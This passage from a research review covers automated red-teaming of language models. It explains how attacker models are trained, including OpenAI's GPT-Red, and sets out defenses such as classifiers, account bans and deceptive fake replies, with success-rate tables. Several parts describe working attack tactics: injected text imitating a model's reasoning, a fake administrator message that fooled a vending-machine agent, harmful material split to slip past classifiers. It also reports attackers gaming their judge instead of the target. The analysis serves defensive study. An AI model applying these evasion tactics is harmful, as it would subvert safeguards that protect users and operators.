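*R*<sub>example</sub> applies to the first attempt and is higher when the attack stays close to a sample written for that goal, which keeps attacks on different goals distinct. *R*<sub>variety</sub> applies to later attempts and equals 1 minus the similarity to the most similar earlier one. *R*<sub>length</sub> penalises long messages, because padding an attack with arbitrary text was an easy way to make it look different. The researchers multiplied the terms so that the attacker couldn't offset a low score on one with a high score on another.

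In one version they measured similarity only after removing the part of each message's numerical representation that reflected its goal. Two messages about different crimes then counted as similar if they used the same tactic. The target for all the attackers was GPT-4 Turbo, and higher variety scores mean more varied attacks:

| Attacker | Variety overall | Variety of style | Answers flagged as unsafe (%) | Answers meeting the goal (%) |
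|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1 | – |
| Rewarded for success only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96 | 0 |
| Rewarded for curiosity | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69 | 1 |
| Goals and examples | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89 | 15 |
| Goals, examples and variety | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86 | 3 |
| Goals, examples and variety of style | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79 | 3 |

The second row shows the collapse. An attacker rewarded only for success succeeded almost every time, but its attacks were nearly identical. The new rewards restored much of the variety, with a modest drop in the success rate.

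Researchers at MIT developed the curiosity reward, which penalises an attacker for repeating itself. MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, reported that it significantly improved the coverage of inputs compared with other automated methods. When OpenAI tested the method, its success rate varied enormously between training runs, and a human reader found its attacks fairly uniform. However, the OpenAI researchers who ran the test had developed a competing method.

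In tests by Beutel and colleagues, a safety classifier flagged most of the target's answers as unsafe, but few of those answers achieved the attacker's goal. The researchers found that their attackers often ignored the goal and focused on triggering the classifier, because doing so provided half of the success reward. They warn that an attacker can earn its reward by exploiting weaknesses in the judge instead of the target. For prompt injection, where the goal-specific test was the only measure of success, training raised the success rate from 2% to between 32% and 42%.

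### Training attacker and defender together

An attacker trained on one fixed target learns that target's weaknesses, and many of its attacks stop working once the developer fixes them. In self-play, researchers train the attacker and the defender at the same time. As the defender learns to resist one attack, the attacker has to find another, and each new attack becomes training data for the defender.

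For prompt injection, where the defender is an agent doing a task for a user, the two rewards are roughly

attacker's reward = *v* × *b*,

defender's reward = (1 − *b*) × *c*.

Here *b* is 1 if the attack works, *v* is 1 if the attack follows the rules of the exercise, and *c* is 1 if the defender finishes the user's task. Each is otherwise 0. Without *c*, the defender could get the maximum score by refusing to do anything.

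Academic groups have applied the same idea to harmful requests. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) describes an earlier system, Self-RedTeam, in which one model with a single set of weights plays both attacker and defender, and each side's gain is the other's loss. The 2026 paper trains its attacker and defender with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several outputs for the same prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. It gives the attacker preliminary training so that the defender doesn't dominate early on. It also replaces all-or-nothing rewards with graded ones, partly to stop the defender from becoming safer by being unhelpful. Both measures help the attacker start learning, because it can't improve if every attempt fails and gets the same score.

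### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

By December 2025 OpenAI was using reinforcement learning to look for prompt injections that worked against its browser agent (OpenAI, *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025). In July 2026 it announced a much larger attacker, GPT-Red. According to Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues in *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI started from GPT-5.5, then its best model, and used about as much computing power as it does for the reinforcement learning of its recent production models. They call this the largest safety training run ever documented.

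Each round starts with an ordinary task for a defender, such as searching the web, reading email or editing code. The software picks one place where an outsider's text could enter, such as a single search result, and gives GPT-Red a malicious goal. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tests it on the defender and revises it. Only the final version it submits earns a reward. Automatic checks give zero reward to an attack that changes anything a real outsider couldn't reach.

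In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often fell back on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders changed which strategy worked best. Suppose one trick works 60% of the time on one defender and never on another, and a second trick does the reverse. An attacker that always uses the first trick succeeds 30% of the time on average, while one that finds out which defender it is facing can get close to 60%. OpenAI trained an early version against nine defenders, then tried the attacks that had succeeded on each defender against the other eight. They didn't always work, which is decent evidence that the attacker had learned to find a particular target's weaknesses, though it did this by probing the target rather than predicting its behaviour in advance.

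Wallace and colleagues also studied self-play in smaller controlled runs. The attacker's success rate fell whenever the defender learned to resist its current approach, then recovered as the attacker found a new one. The attacker began with blunt orders to disregard earlier instructions and later found more elaborate attacks, including what OpenAI calls a fake chain of thought, in which the injected text imitates the target's private reasoning. Later versions of the attacker did better than earlier ones against almost every version of the defender, so the attacker wasn't just replacing old attacks with new ones. Self-play also made defenders more robust than training against a fixed attacker did.

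One of these experiments bears on whether attackers learn from a target's replies. The researchers gave a model without refusal training the same number of queries in two conditions. In one it wrote independent attacks, and in the other it saw the result of each attempt before making the next. The sequential attacker succeeded more often, and its lead grew with the number of queries. Hu and colleagues found the reverse with PAIR and a small attacker, so this result supports the suspicion that stronger models make better use of feedback. However, the feedback was unusually rich and could include the defender's whole sequence of actions, the probabilities behind its words and comments from judge models, so the gain can't be attributed to the text of the replies alone. The attacker's task was also to make a model break its developer's instructions, such as never using a certain word, rather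 than to obtain harmful answers.

### People, a prompted model and a vending machine

OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports the best-known result. OpenAI recreated the scenarios from a prompt-injection contest for human red teamers, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the humans. It had not been trained on the scenarios or the goals.

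GPT-5.1 was a fairly easy target by then. It came out before OpenAI began training its models on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors, so the 84% is weak evidence of how GPT-Red would do against a current model. The contest also fixed the scenarios and goals in advance, so people got no credit for thinking of a new way to attack. Wallace and colleagues say the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than people in general, because people may find scenarios or classes of attack that it wouldn't consider.

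They ran GPT-5.5 on the same scenarios to see how much of GPT-Red's advantage came from its special training. When GPT-5.5 wrote a single attack without access to the target, it did about as well as the people. It did much better when it could test its drafts on the target, and GPT-Red did better still. Since GPT-Red began as GPT-5.5, its lead over GPT-5.5 can't be due to a more capable starting model. A benchmark score wouldn't have revealed that lead, and the same is true of the other specialised attackers that depart from the capability trend.

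A second comparison gave a similar result. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to make a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini leak private data in ten scenarios. They had the same tools and could apply what they learned in one scenario to the next. GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-Red on the easy scenarios but then stopped making progress, while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones. Training seems to have mattered most in the harder scenarios, though with ten scenarios and three runs for each model, the size of the difference is uncertain.

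OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a working product, an Andon Labs AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent chats with customers, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red got a description of the system and a close simulation to practise on. Its three objectives were to cut the price of an expensive item to the $0.50 minimum, get the agent to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. It achieved all three against the real agent. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses and says new safeguards are being tested.

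The winning attack was a message disguised as one from a trusted administrator. The agent evidently had no reliable way to check who sent it, the same weakness that lets a user pass as a doctor. The test shows that an attack developed in simulation can work on a live system, but an outsider without an accurate simulation would have had to practise on the live system, where someone might have noticed the attempts.

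### GPT-5.6 after training on the attacks

GPT-Red was meant to produce training material. OpenAI added GPT-Red's prompt injections to the training of GPT-5.6, and reports that the main version, GPT-5.6 Sol, fails on 0.05% of the direct ones. Direct injections arrive in a message to the model, while indirect injections arrive in outside material such as a web page.

The 0.05% is one of several results, and the others are mostly worse:

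| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Attacks that worked (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05 |
| Direct injections that imitate the target's reasoning | 4.1 |
| GPT-Red's new attacks in the contest scenarios | under 4 |
| Attacks and kinds of task kept out of training | 11 to nearly 50 |
| Human attacks from the contest | 0 |

The second row's rate is a large improvement, because the same attacks had worked on GPT-5.1 94.8% of the time. That rate is still about 80 times the headline rate, so an average over all direct injections can hide a type that works far more often. The fourth row's rate is high partly because OpenAI designed the tests to be hard. For one test, it sorted GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. Other tests used whole sets of tasks that GPT-5.6 hadn't trained on, including all the agentic coding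 tasks. These results are more informative about how GPT-5.6 might handle an attack that OpenAI hasn't thought of. The zero in the last row comes from replaying old attacks that nobody had adapted to GPT-5.6.

The 0.05% also can't be compared directly with the earlier 84%. The 84% is the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red found an indirect injection that worked, while the 0.05% is the share of single direct injections that worked. The two figures therefore don't mean that training cut GPT-Red's success by a factor of more than a thousand. By the formula for repeated attempts, a 0.05% chance per attempt could give an attacker up to a 39% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. The chance would be lower if the successful attacks came from a few weak scenarios.

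GPT-5.6 appears to have become robust without becoming less helpful. The defender's reward depended on finishing the user's task, and OpenAI reports no loss of general ability and no increase in needless refusals.

The improvement continued with the next models, though unevenly. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), resistance to indirect injections rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures fell by a factor of about 18. A Chinese news report by 鲍, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, gives OpenAI's figures for two cheaper models, 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol and 95.80% for GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI used the GPT-Red approach for these too, so the method evidently doesn't protect every model equally.

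### Does the training carry over to refusals?

Prompt injection mostly works by making a model mistake the source of its instructions. OpenAI's defense is to train the model to rank instructions by source, with the system's and developer's above the user's and text from web pages or tools at the bottom. A better grasp of this ranking won't help the model when a user asks for help with a crime, because the source is already clear and the model has to judge the content of the request.

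GPT-Red got some practice at talking models out of refusals, both in one message and over several turns. In these exercises, a judge scored how close the defender's answer came to the most harmful answer possible. This standard is stricter than checking that the defender didn't refuse, and it lets the attacker learn from partial success. OpenAI rejected attacks that already contained the harmful material and only asked for something like a translation, since the answer would give the attacker nothing new. It also rejected conversations that no real user would plausibly have.

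But Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on such jailbreaks than on prompt injection. The attacks they describe adding to GPT-5.6's training, and all the attacks they tested it with, were prompt injections. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused less often than GPT-6 Astra in a fixed set of jailbreak tests about biology, violence and cyberattacks. Some jailbreaks therefore still worked on GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it almost never fell for GPT-Red's direct injections.

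Those tests were deliberately hard on Sol. The prompts came from GPT-Red and other attackers instructed to jailbreak earlier models, so OpenAI expected the earlier models to do worse. The tests also left out the classifiers that protect the public product and so measured only the model's own refusals.

### Conversations and images

gmagazine's *OpenAI Details GPT-Red* says OpenAI concedes that multi-turn and image-based attacks still need people. The technical paper says only that GPT-Red has had less training on them. GPT-Red can produce both kinds. OpenAI gave it an image generator and had it hide instructions in pictures such as advertisements and scanned documents, and some of its exercises let it build up an attack over a conversation. The paper doesn't report separate success rates for either kind, so people may still be better at them.

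OpenAI has since made automated multi-turn attacks part of its regular testing. For Astra, the company used attackers that adapt their strategy to the model's answers over several turns. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models.

### Robustness to other attackers

A defender trained against GPT-Red might learn to resist only the kinds of attack GPT-Red tends to use. Self-play with many opponents reduces that risk but can't remove it, because every attack in the training comes from the same family of models. OpenAI tried to check for this with Astra. Half of the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker whose output OpenAI had kept out of the training data. The multi-turn attackers were also new to Astra, and OpenAI describes them as quite different from those used in training. Astra did well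 on both tests, which is better evidence of general resistance than doing well against GPT-Red alone, though OpenAI built or chose these attackers too. OpenAI also ran prompt-injection tests on Astra with Gray Swan, an outside company that specialises in such attacks.

Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the main experiments, because the company keeps GPT-Red internal so that its skills don't reach real attackers. *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) presents this decision as a sign of how dangerous the model is. OpenAI's reason is sound, but the secrecy also means that other companies can't use GPT-Red to test their own models, and that all the published success rates are OpenAI's measurements of its own products.

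Secrecy doesn't stop others from training their own attackers, and they don't need OpenAI's budget to start. Hu and colleagues trained a small attacker during the attack itself. Such an attacker learns from whatever weaknesses remain in its target, including any that GPT-Red never found.

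## What stops or slows an attacking model

An attacker working through a chat window needs a wording that the target will answer, enough attempts to find that wording, access to the reply, and a way to tell whether the attack worked. A defender can try to take away any of these. Safety training reduces the number of wordings that work, and account limits the number of attempts. Classifiers can hold back a reply that the model has generated, and misleading replies can make the attacker stop before it has obtained anything.

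### Training the target to refuse more reliably

Better safety training lowers the chance that any one message works, which slows every kind of attacker. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's jailbreak tests on cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried each request 20 times could still get past Astra's refusals on as many as 83% of requests, although classifiers might block the answers.

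Training on known attacks, such as GPT-Red's, leaves gaps, and resistance can also drop from one version to the next. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI adjusted what both GPT-6.2 models refuse after noticing that they resisted jailbreaks less well.

SecureBio, an outside tester, found another lapse before GPT-6.2 Astra's release in November. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes several versions of the model with different safeguards. With the classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused requests about evading biological screening, unlike GPT-6 Astra in the same condition. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the other safeguards had compensated for the gap in the model's training.

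### Two early defenses against PAIR

Chao and colleagues tested PAIR against two defenses that leave the model's training alone. The first is a filter for unnatural text, which measures perplexity, or how badly a language model predicts a message:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> ln *p*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*i*−1</sub>)).

Here *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>*n*</sub> are the message's tokens, and *p* is the probability the model gives each one given the tokens before it. The score is low for ordinary prose, harmful or not, and high for gibberish. Chao and colleagues set the cut-off at the highest score among their 100 plain harmful requests, so all of those requests would pass.

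The second defense, SmoothLLM, makes ten copies of the message, changes 10% of the characters in each at random, and goes by how the model responds to most of the copies. A string from a token-level search tends to stop working when a few characters change, while a persuasive paragraph with typing errors still makes sense. These are the success rates in per cent:

| Target | PAIR, no defense | PAIR, text filter | PAIR, SmoothLLM | Strings, no defense | Strings, text filter | Strings, SmoothLLM |
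|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 88 | 81 | 39 | 56 | 3 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51 | 17 | 10 | 57 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 48 | 40 | 25 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The text filter stopped nearly all the strings, but PAIR still succeeded 40% of the time against GPT-4. SmoothLLM did better, but it runs the model ten times for each message. The large drop in PAIR's success rate on GPT-3.5 is puzzling, because the filter checks only the prompt. The prompts that had worked on GPT-3.5 may have been less natural, or some may have failed when the researchers sent them again.

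The test favoured the defender because PAIR's prompts were developed against undefended models and then sent unchanged to the defended ones. The attacking model got no feedback when a prompt was blocked, so it could not write another in response. PAIR's 40% is therefore a low estimate of what it could have achieved against the filter.

### Classifiers that read the conversation

A classifier can read the user's message, the model's answer or both, and block the exchange if it finds something dangerous. An attacker then has to get past two systems with the same message. If the model complies with a share *a* of the attacks and the classifier misses a share *c* of the resulting answers, then

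share of attacks that succeed = *a* × *c*,

provided that the two fail independently. With *a* at 8.5% and *c* at 5%, about 0.4% of attacks would succeed. The real figure is likely to be higher, because a disguise that hides a request's purpose from the model may hide it from the classifier too.

In the study that proposed misleading replies, Zhao and colleagues compared three simple defenses on GPT-4.1 mini. One was a reminder in the model's instructions to answer responsibly. Another was the input filter that they had tested against PAIR. The third was an output filter, in which three copies of GPT-4.1 mini examined the answer. The attacks were the conversational X-Teaming and DAGR, a single-message attack by some of the same researchers. Averaging Zhao and colleagues' results over four sets of requests gives these success rates, in per cent:

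| Defense | DAGR | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87 | 91 |
| Reminder | 33 | 80 |
| Input filter | 55 | 66 |
| Output filter | 46 | 15 |

The output filter did far better than the other defenses against the conversational attack. The attacking model can approach the subject gradually, so that no message looks very suspicious, but the answer still has to contain the harmful material. Against DAGR, the reminder did best. A developer who tested only one of these attacks could easily choose the wrong defense for the other.

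### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented classifiers in commercial use. The company writes a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what the model may and may not help with. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making certain weapons chemicals. Anthropic generates artificial examples from the rules and trains the classifiers on them. The main aim is to stop universal jailbreaks, which are especially valuable to an attacker because a single strategy works on many requests, without a new search for each one.

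According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a prototype withstood thousands of hours of attacks by people but refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of extra computing. Anthropic then built a more practical version and found it similarly robust in tests with artificial data. The human attackers therefore tested a stricter system than the practical one.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first-generation classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. In a public contest that offered rewards for breaking them, people found one universal jailbreak. Further testing exposed two broad weaknesses. Some attacks split harmful material into innocent-looking pieces, and others got the model to disguise its answer. The classifiers missed these attacks partly because they judged inputs and outputs separately.

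Evading the classifiers sometimes made the model's answers much worse. Some jailbreaks reduced its score on a set of hard science questions from 74% to as low as 32%, a relative drop, or "jailbreak tax", of 57%. Others reduced it less, and Anthropic expects attackers to find new jailbreaks that preserve more of the model's ability.

Anthropic's first remedy was a classifier that reads the answer together with the request. It more than halved the number of successful jailbreaks by human testers but raised computing costs by 50%. To cut the cost, the company put a cheap first stage in front that screens everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more accurate second stage. The two stages combine as follows:

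share of harmful exchanges caught = *s*<sub>1</sub> × *s*<sub>2</sub>,

share of harmless exchanges blocked = *f*<sub>1</sub> × *f*<sub>2</sub>.

Here *s*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>1</sub> are the shares of harmful and harmless exchanges that the first stage passes on, and *s*<sub>2</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub> are the shares of those that the second stage blocks. Suppose the first stage passes on 99% of harmful exchanges and 10% of harmless ones, and the second blocks 95% of the harmful exchanges it receives and 1% of the harmless ones. The system then blocks 94% of all harmful exchanges and 0.1% of all harmless ones. The second stage, which takes more compute, runs on about a tenth of the traffic. The system can tolerate many false alarms from the first stage, but any harmful exchange that the first stage misses gets through.

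The first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on activations the model already produces. Anthropic argues that an attacker will find these activations harder to manipulate than the model's words. Chua and colleagues' measurements partly support this. Under PAIR's attacks, the signal of harm came back while the model was writing its answer, so a probe that monitors the whole exchange could still stop it.

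Over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one high-risk vulnerability in the new system and no universal jailbreak. This result isn't directly comparable to the first generation's 4.4%, because the attacks were different and a rate per attempt also depends on how many hopeless attempts the testers made. The hours of testing are better evidence, because testers with that much time can change their approach when the system blocks them.

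Claude Fable 5 also has two-stage classifiers. SC Media reports that Anthropic trained new ones for it, partly on attacks by its own automated red teamers. When the classifiers detect a request about hacking, the system blocks it or passes it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. An attacker may still get an answer, but without the abilities that make Fable 5 dangerous. Anthropic says in the system card that Fable 5 therefore scores about the same as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks.

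Anthropic had to fix these classifiers within weeks of the release. After a jailbreak technique prompted US export controls, the company added a classifier that blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). That is a strong result against a known technique, but it doesn't predict how well the classifier will block new ones. In the system card for the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, which leaves open whether less serious ones exist.

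### Watching accounts and limiting attempts

PAIR and TAP start a new conversation for each attempt, so a defense that checks one conversation at a time can't detect that the same user has tried thirty versions of the same request. Monitoring the account can reveal the pattern. The company can then slow the user down, restrict what the model will discuss, or close the account.

The benefit can be large because attackers depend so heavily on repeated attempts. Suppose each attempt works with probability *p*, each failed attempt raises a flag with probability *f*, and the company closes the account after *m* flags. Then

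P(success before the ban) = 1 − [(1 − *p*)*f* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)]<sup>*m*</sup>.

The fraction in brackets is the chance that the attacker raises another flag before it succeeds, and this must happen *m* times before the attacker is banned. If *p* is 1%, *f* is 30% and *m* is 3, the attacker succeeds about 9% of the time. With 100 attempts and no ban, it would succeed about 63% of the time. A ban helps much less if the attacker can easily open another account.

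Astra refuses a broader range of requests about cyberattacks from users OpenAI considers a higher risk, and the monitoring systems use more context for those users. OpenAI also looks for misuse after the fact and keeps a team on call around the clock to deal with newly discovered jailbreaks. It doesn't say how many attackers these measures stop, and outsiders can't easily measure it, since a proper test would require behaving like a criminal on a live service.

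### Misleading the attacker

Zhao and colleagues' defense, ProAct, exploits the attacker's reliance on a judge. One model checks whether the target has refused. If it has, a second model writes a fake answer that looks like a successful jailbreak but contains nothing harmful, often meaningless text presented as encoded instructions. This model sees only a short summary of the request, to avoid writing something dangerous by accident. A third model checks whether the fake passes as a real jailbreak, and the second revises it until it passes or the attempts run out. The attacker receives the fake, records a success and stops.

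The table gives success rates on one set of 100 requests, in per cent:

| Attack | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 mini with ProAct | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B with ProAct | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-20b with ProAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| TAP | 68 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| DAGR | 88 | 33 | 78 | 14 | 87 | 3 |
| X-Teaming | 94 | 28 | 79 | 69 | 76 | 3 |

ProAct nearly eliminated PAIR's successes but barely slowed X-Teaming against Llama 3. One likely reason is that ProAct sends a fake answer only after the target refuses, so it does nothing when a conversation leads the target to a harmful answer without a refusal.

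Combining ProAct with the output filter, so that the filter also triggered fake responses, worked better against X-Teaming than against DAGR. On GPT-4.1 mini, X-Teaming's average success rate fell from 15% to about 1%, while DAGR's fell from 46% to 37%, slightly above the 35% with ProAct alone.

Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to judge the fakes while preparing them and to run the attacks, including the attackers' judges, so a fake that had fooled the first judge was likely to fool the second. They also showed 100 fakes to a judge based on GPT-5, which rated their compliance 4.52 out of 5 on average. The fakes can evidently fool a stronger model too, but these judges were asked only to score the replies and were not warned that some might be fake.

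The formula for bans applies here too, because an attacker that believes a fake answer stops trying, as if it had been banned after one flag. If each attempt has a 5% chance of working and the attacker believes 90% of the fakes, it gets a real answer only 5.5% of the time. If it believes none of them and keeps going, its chance of getting a real answer rises to about 72% after 25 attempts. ProAct doesn't make any single attempt less likely to work, so it protects the target only while attackers believe the fakes. A person who wanted to use the fake instructions would also soon discover that they were meaningless.

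### Attackers that know about the defense

Zhao and colleagues didn't test an attacker that had been told about ProAct. Their attackers received the defended system's replies, which makes the test harder than Chao and colleagues' test of the text filter, but they were given no sign that the replies might be deceptive.

A static test replays attacks that somebody prepared for an undefended model. An adaptive test lets the attacker design its attack for the defense. Let *S*(*A*) be the success rate of a set of prompts *A* against the defended model, and let *A*<sub>0</sub> be the set prepared without the defense. Then

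*S*(*A*<sub>0</sub>) ≤ max<sub>*A*</sub> *S*(*A*).

A static test measures how often a fixed set of attacks gets past a defense. A determined attacker will adapt its attacks to the defense, which can make them succeed much more often. Adaptive tests have broken many defenses that looked strong when first published.

Telling the attacking model how a defense works is a fair test, because real attackers can learn about the defense too. Researchers publish their methods, companies describe their safeguards in system cards, and anyone with an account can learn something from what the system blocks. A defense that depends on secrecy may also fail everywhere at once when somebody explains it online. Cryptographers likewise assume that an opponent knows everything about a system except the secret key.

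Keeping a defense secret still has some value, because an attacker who has to discover it by trial and error uses up attempts, and account monitoring may catch the attacker in the meantime. A test in which the attacker knows everything about the defense can therefore overstate the danger from an ordinary user. Such a test is still the safer basis for claiming that a defense works, and a developer can separately report how long attackers took without that knowledge.

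Static tests can check whether an old weakness has returned. OpenAI replayed jailbreaks from earlier testing periods on Astra for this purpose. Finding new weaknesses requires a fresh search, which can take a lot of compute. In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that it used more than 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single GPU, to find universal jailbreaks automatically. The company planned to continue automated testing after the release because attackers would also keep adapting.

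### What the defenses cost

Harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones, so most of what even a very accurate classifier blocks can be harmless. Suppose one exchange in 10,000 is harmful and the classifier catches 95% of harmful exchanges. If it also blocks 0.05% of harmless exchanges, 84% of everything it blocks is harmless. If it blocks 0.38% of harmless exchanges, the share is 98%.

At the rates Anthropic reports, its old Constitutional Classifiers would wrongly refuse about 3,800 of every million harmless exchanges, and the new ones about 500. The old system also added 23.7% to computing costs, compared with about 1% for the new one. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic's paper on the new system, says that the old system's costs had limited where the company could use it.

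Zhao and colleagues measured the extra text that each of their defenses had to process. The table gives the average number of tokens per task, over 100 harmless tasks and 100 attacks:

| Defense | Harmless task, read | Harmless task, written | Attack, read | Attack, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 53 | 0 | 53 | 0 |
| Input filter | 267 | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| Output filter | 1,710 | 2,037 | 1,710 | 3,719 |
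| ProAct | 374 | 3 | 1,476 | 814 |

The output filter did best against X-Teaming but was by far the most expensive defense to run. Users may also have to wait while it writes about 2,000 tokens on a harmless answer. ProAct adds little expense when the target doesn't refuse, and Zhao and colleagues found that it didn't lower scores on a standard test of following instructions. But that test is weak evidence of how ProAct affects people whose harmless questions the model wrongly refuses. ProAct would give them a fake answer instead of a refusal that might have explained the problem or offered an alternative.

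Safeguards on the strongest models have had some of the most noticeable drawbacks. Fable 5 passed many biology questions to Opus 4.8, and Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of questions affected "sometimes comically" broad. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reduced the false alarms but deliberately kept a wide safety margin on cybersecurity, and its classifiers are still triggered more often than those on Claude Opus 5. All Fable 5 users also had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, which reduced their privacy.

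OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it eventually wants them to. They can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including some that has no obvious connection with cybersecurity. Security researchers, who ask many of the same questions as criminals, are the most likely to run into them. OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and release by several weeks, partly to strengthen its protections against misuse.

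Both companies try to reduce the burden on specialists by checking who they are. OpenAI gives selected testers and defenders wider access to Astra's cybersecurity abilities. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for two versions of one model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

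## How secure a model is behind an interface

Classifiers, account limits and updates all depend on the company running the model on its own computers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave them out, so a closed model, which outsiders reach only through a chat window or programming interface, ought to be much harder to misuse. But PAIR and its successors need only that kind of access, which suggests an argument that hiding the weights gives little protection:

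1. An attacker only has to send text and read the replies.
2. Attempts cost very little.
3. Anyone can download an open-weight model that is able to write the attacks.
4. The provider can't tell an attacker's messages from ordinary use.

Each of these claims is partly true but leaves out something that makes a closed model harder to attack. If they were completely true, an attacker could keep trying unnoticed, at almost no cost, until something worked.

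### What hidden weights prevent

PAIR is good evidence that some attacks can work through text alone, without access to the model's weights. Chao and colleagues found that it succeeded more often on Vicuna than a token-level search that uses the weights. The search took nearly two hours per request on a specialised processor and used 72 gigabytes of memory, while PAIR took about half a minute and could run on an ordinary computer.

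Someone who has a model's weights can do better than a token-level search by retraining the model to stop refusing, and then needs no jailbreak. Panfilov and colleagues did this to 22 open-weight models to use them as attackers. Nobody can do the same to a closed model without stealing its weights. An attacker who talks a closed model into answering one request usually has to start again with the next, and may fail.

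Hidden weights also keep the other safeguards in place. A company can put a classifier in front of its model and be sure every message passes through it. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a classifier too, but a criminal running the model will leave the classifier out.

### What an attempt costs

The best-known cost figures come from PAIR's original experiments. A successful attack on Vicuna took 34 seconds on average and cost $0.026 in fees for the models. Those numbers describe an easy target. Against a model that usually resists, most of the cost comes from failed attempts, which an average over successes leaves out. If PAIR succeeds on a share *s* of requests after *q* messages on average, and uses its full budget of 90 messages on each of the others, then

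messages per success = *q* + 90(1 − *s*)/*s*.

The table applies this to Chao and colleagues' results. The last column assumes every message costs about a quarter of a cent, as on Vicuna, though closed models may well cost more.

| Target | Success rate (%) | Messages per success, successes only | Messages per success, failures included | Cost per success ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 88 | 10.0 | 22 | 0.06 |
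| Gemini Pro | 73 | 23.5 | 57 | 0.15 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51 | 33.0 | 119 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4 | 48 | 23.7 | 121 | 0.32 |
| Llama 2 | 4 | 56.0 | 2,216 | 5.76 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3 | 13.7 | 2,924 | 7.60 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0 | – | – | – |

The claim that attempts are cheap still holds, since even the most expensive success here cost less than $8. But an attacker needed about 130 times as many messages to get one answer from Claude Instant as from Vicuna, and the provider might notice any of them, because each is about a forbidden subject. Against Claude 2.1, as many as 9,000 messages achieved nothing. We can therefore infer almost nothing from the three-cent figure about a model that resists well.

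There is no comparable figure for the cost of attacking today's strongest systems. OpenAI's search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 took more than 700,000 GPU hours, but that doesn't show how much an attacker would have to spend, because OpenAI was looking for a method that works on many requests and a criminal may need only one answer.

Price is evidently not much of an obstacle to criminals, who often don't pay in full for access to a model. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that one seller of hacking tools said he had bought a key to Claude's programming interface from a grey-market reseller for $4. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) describes attackers who stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks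 at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent built to take over models that their owners have left exposed online.

### Attackers that anyone can download

The claim about open-weight attackers is the hardest to dispute, because capable models are free to download and removing their refusals takes much less skill than building them. The main counterargument is that an attacking model is less effective against a target more capable than itself.

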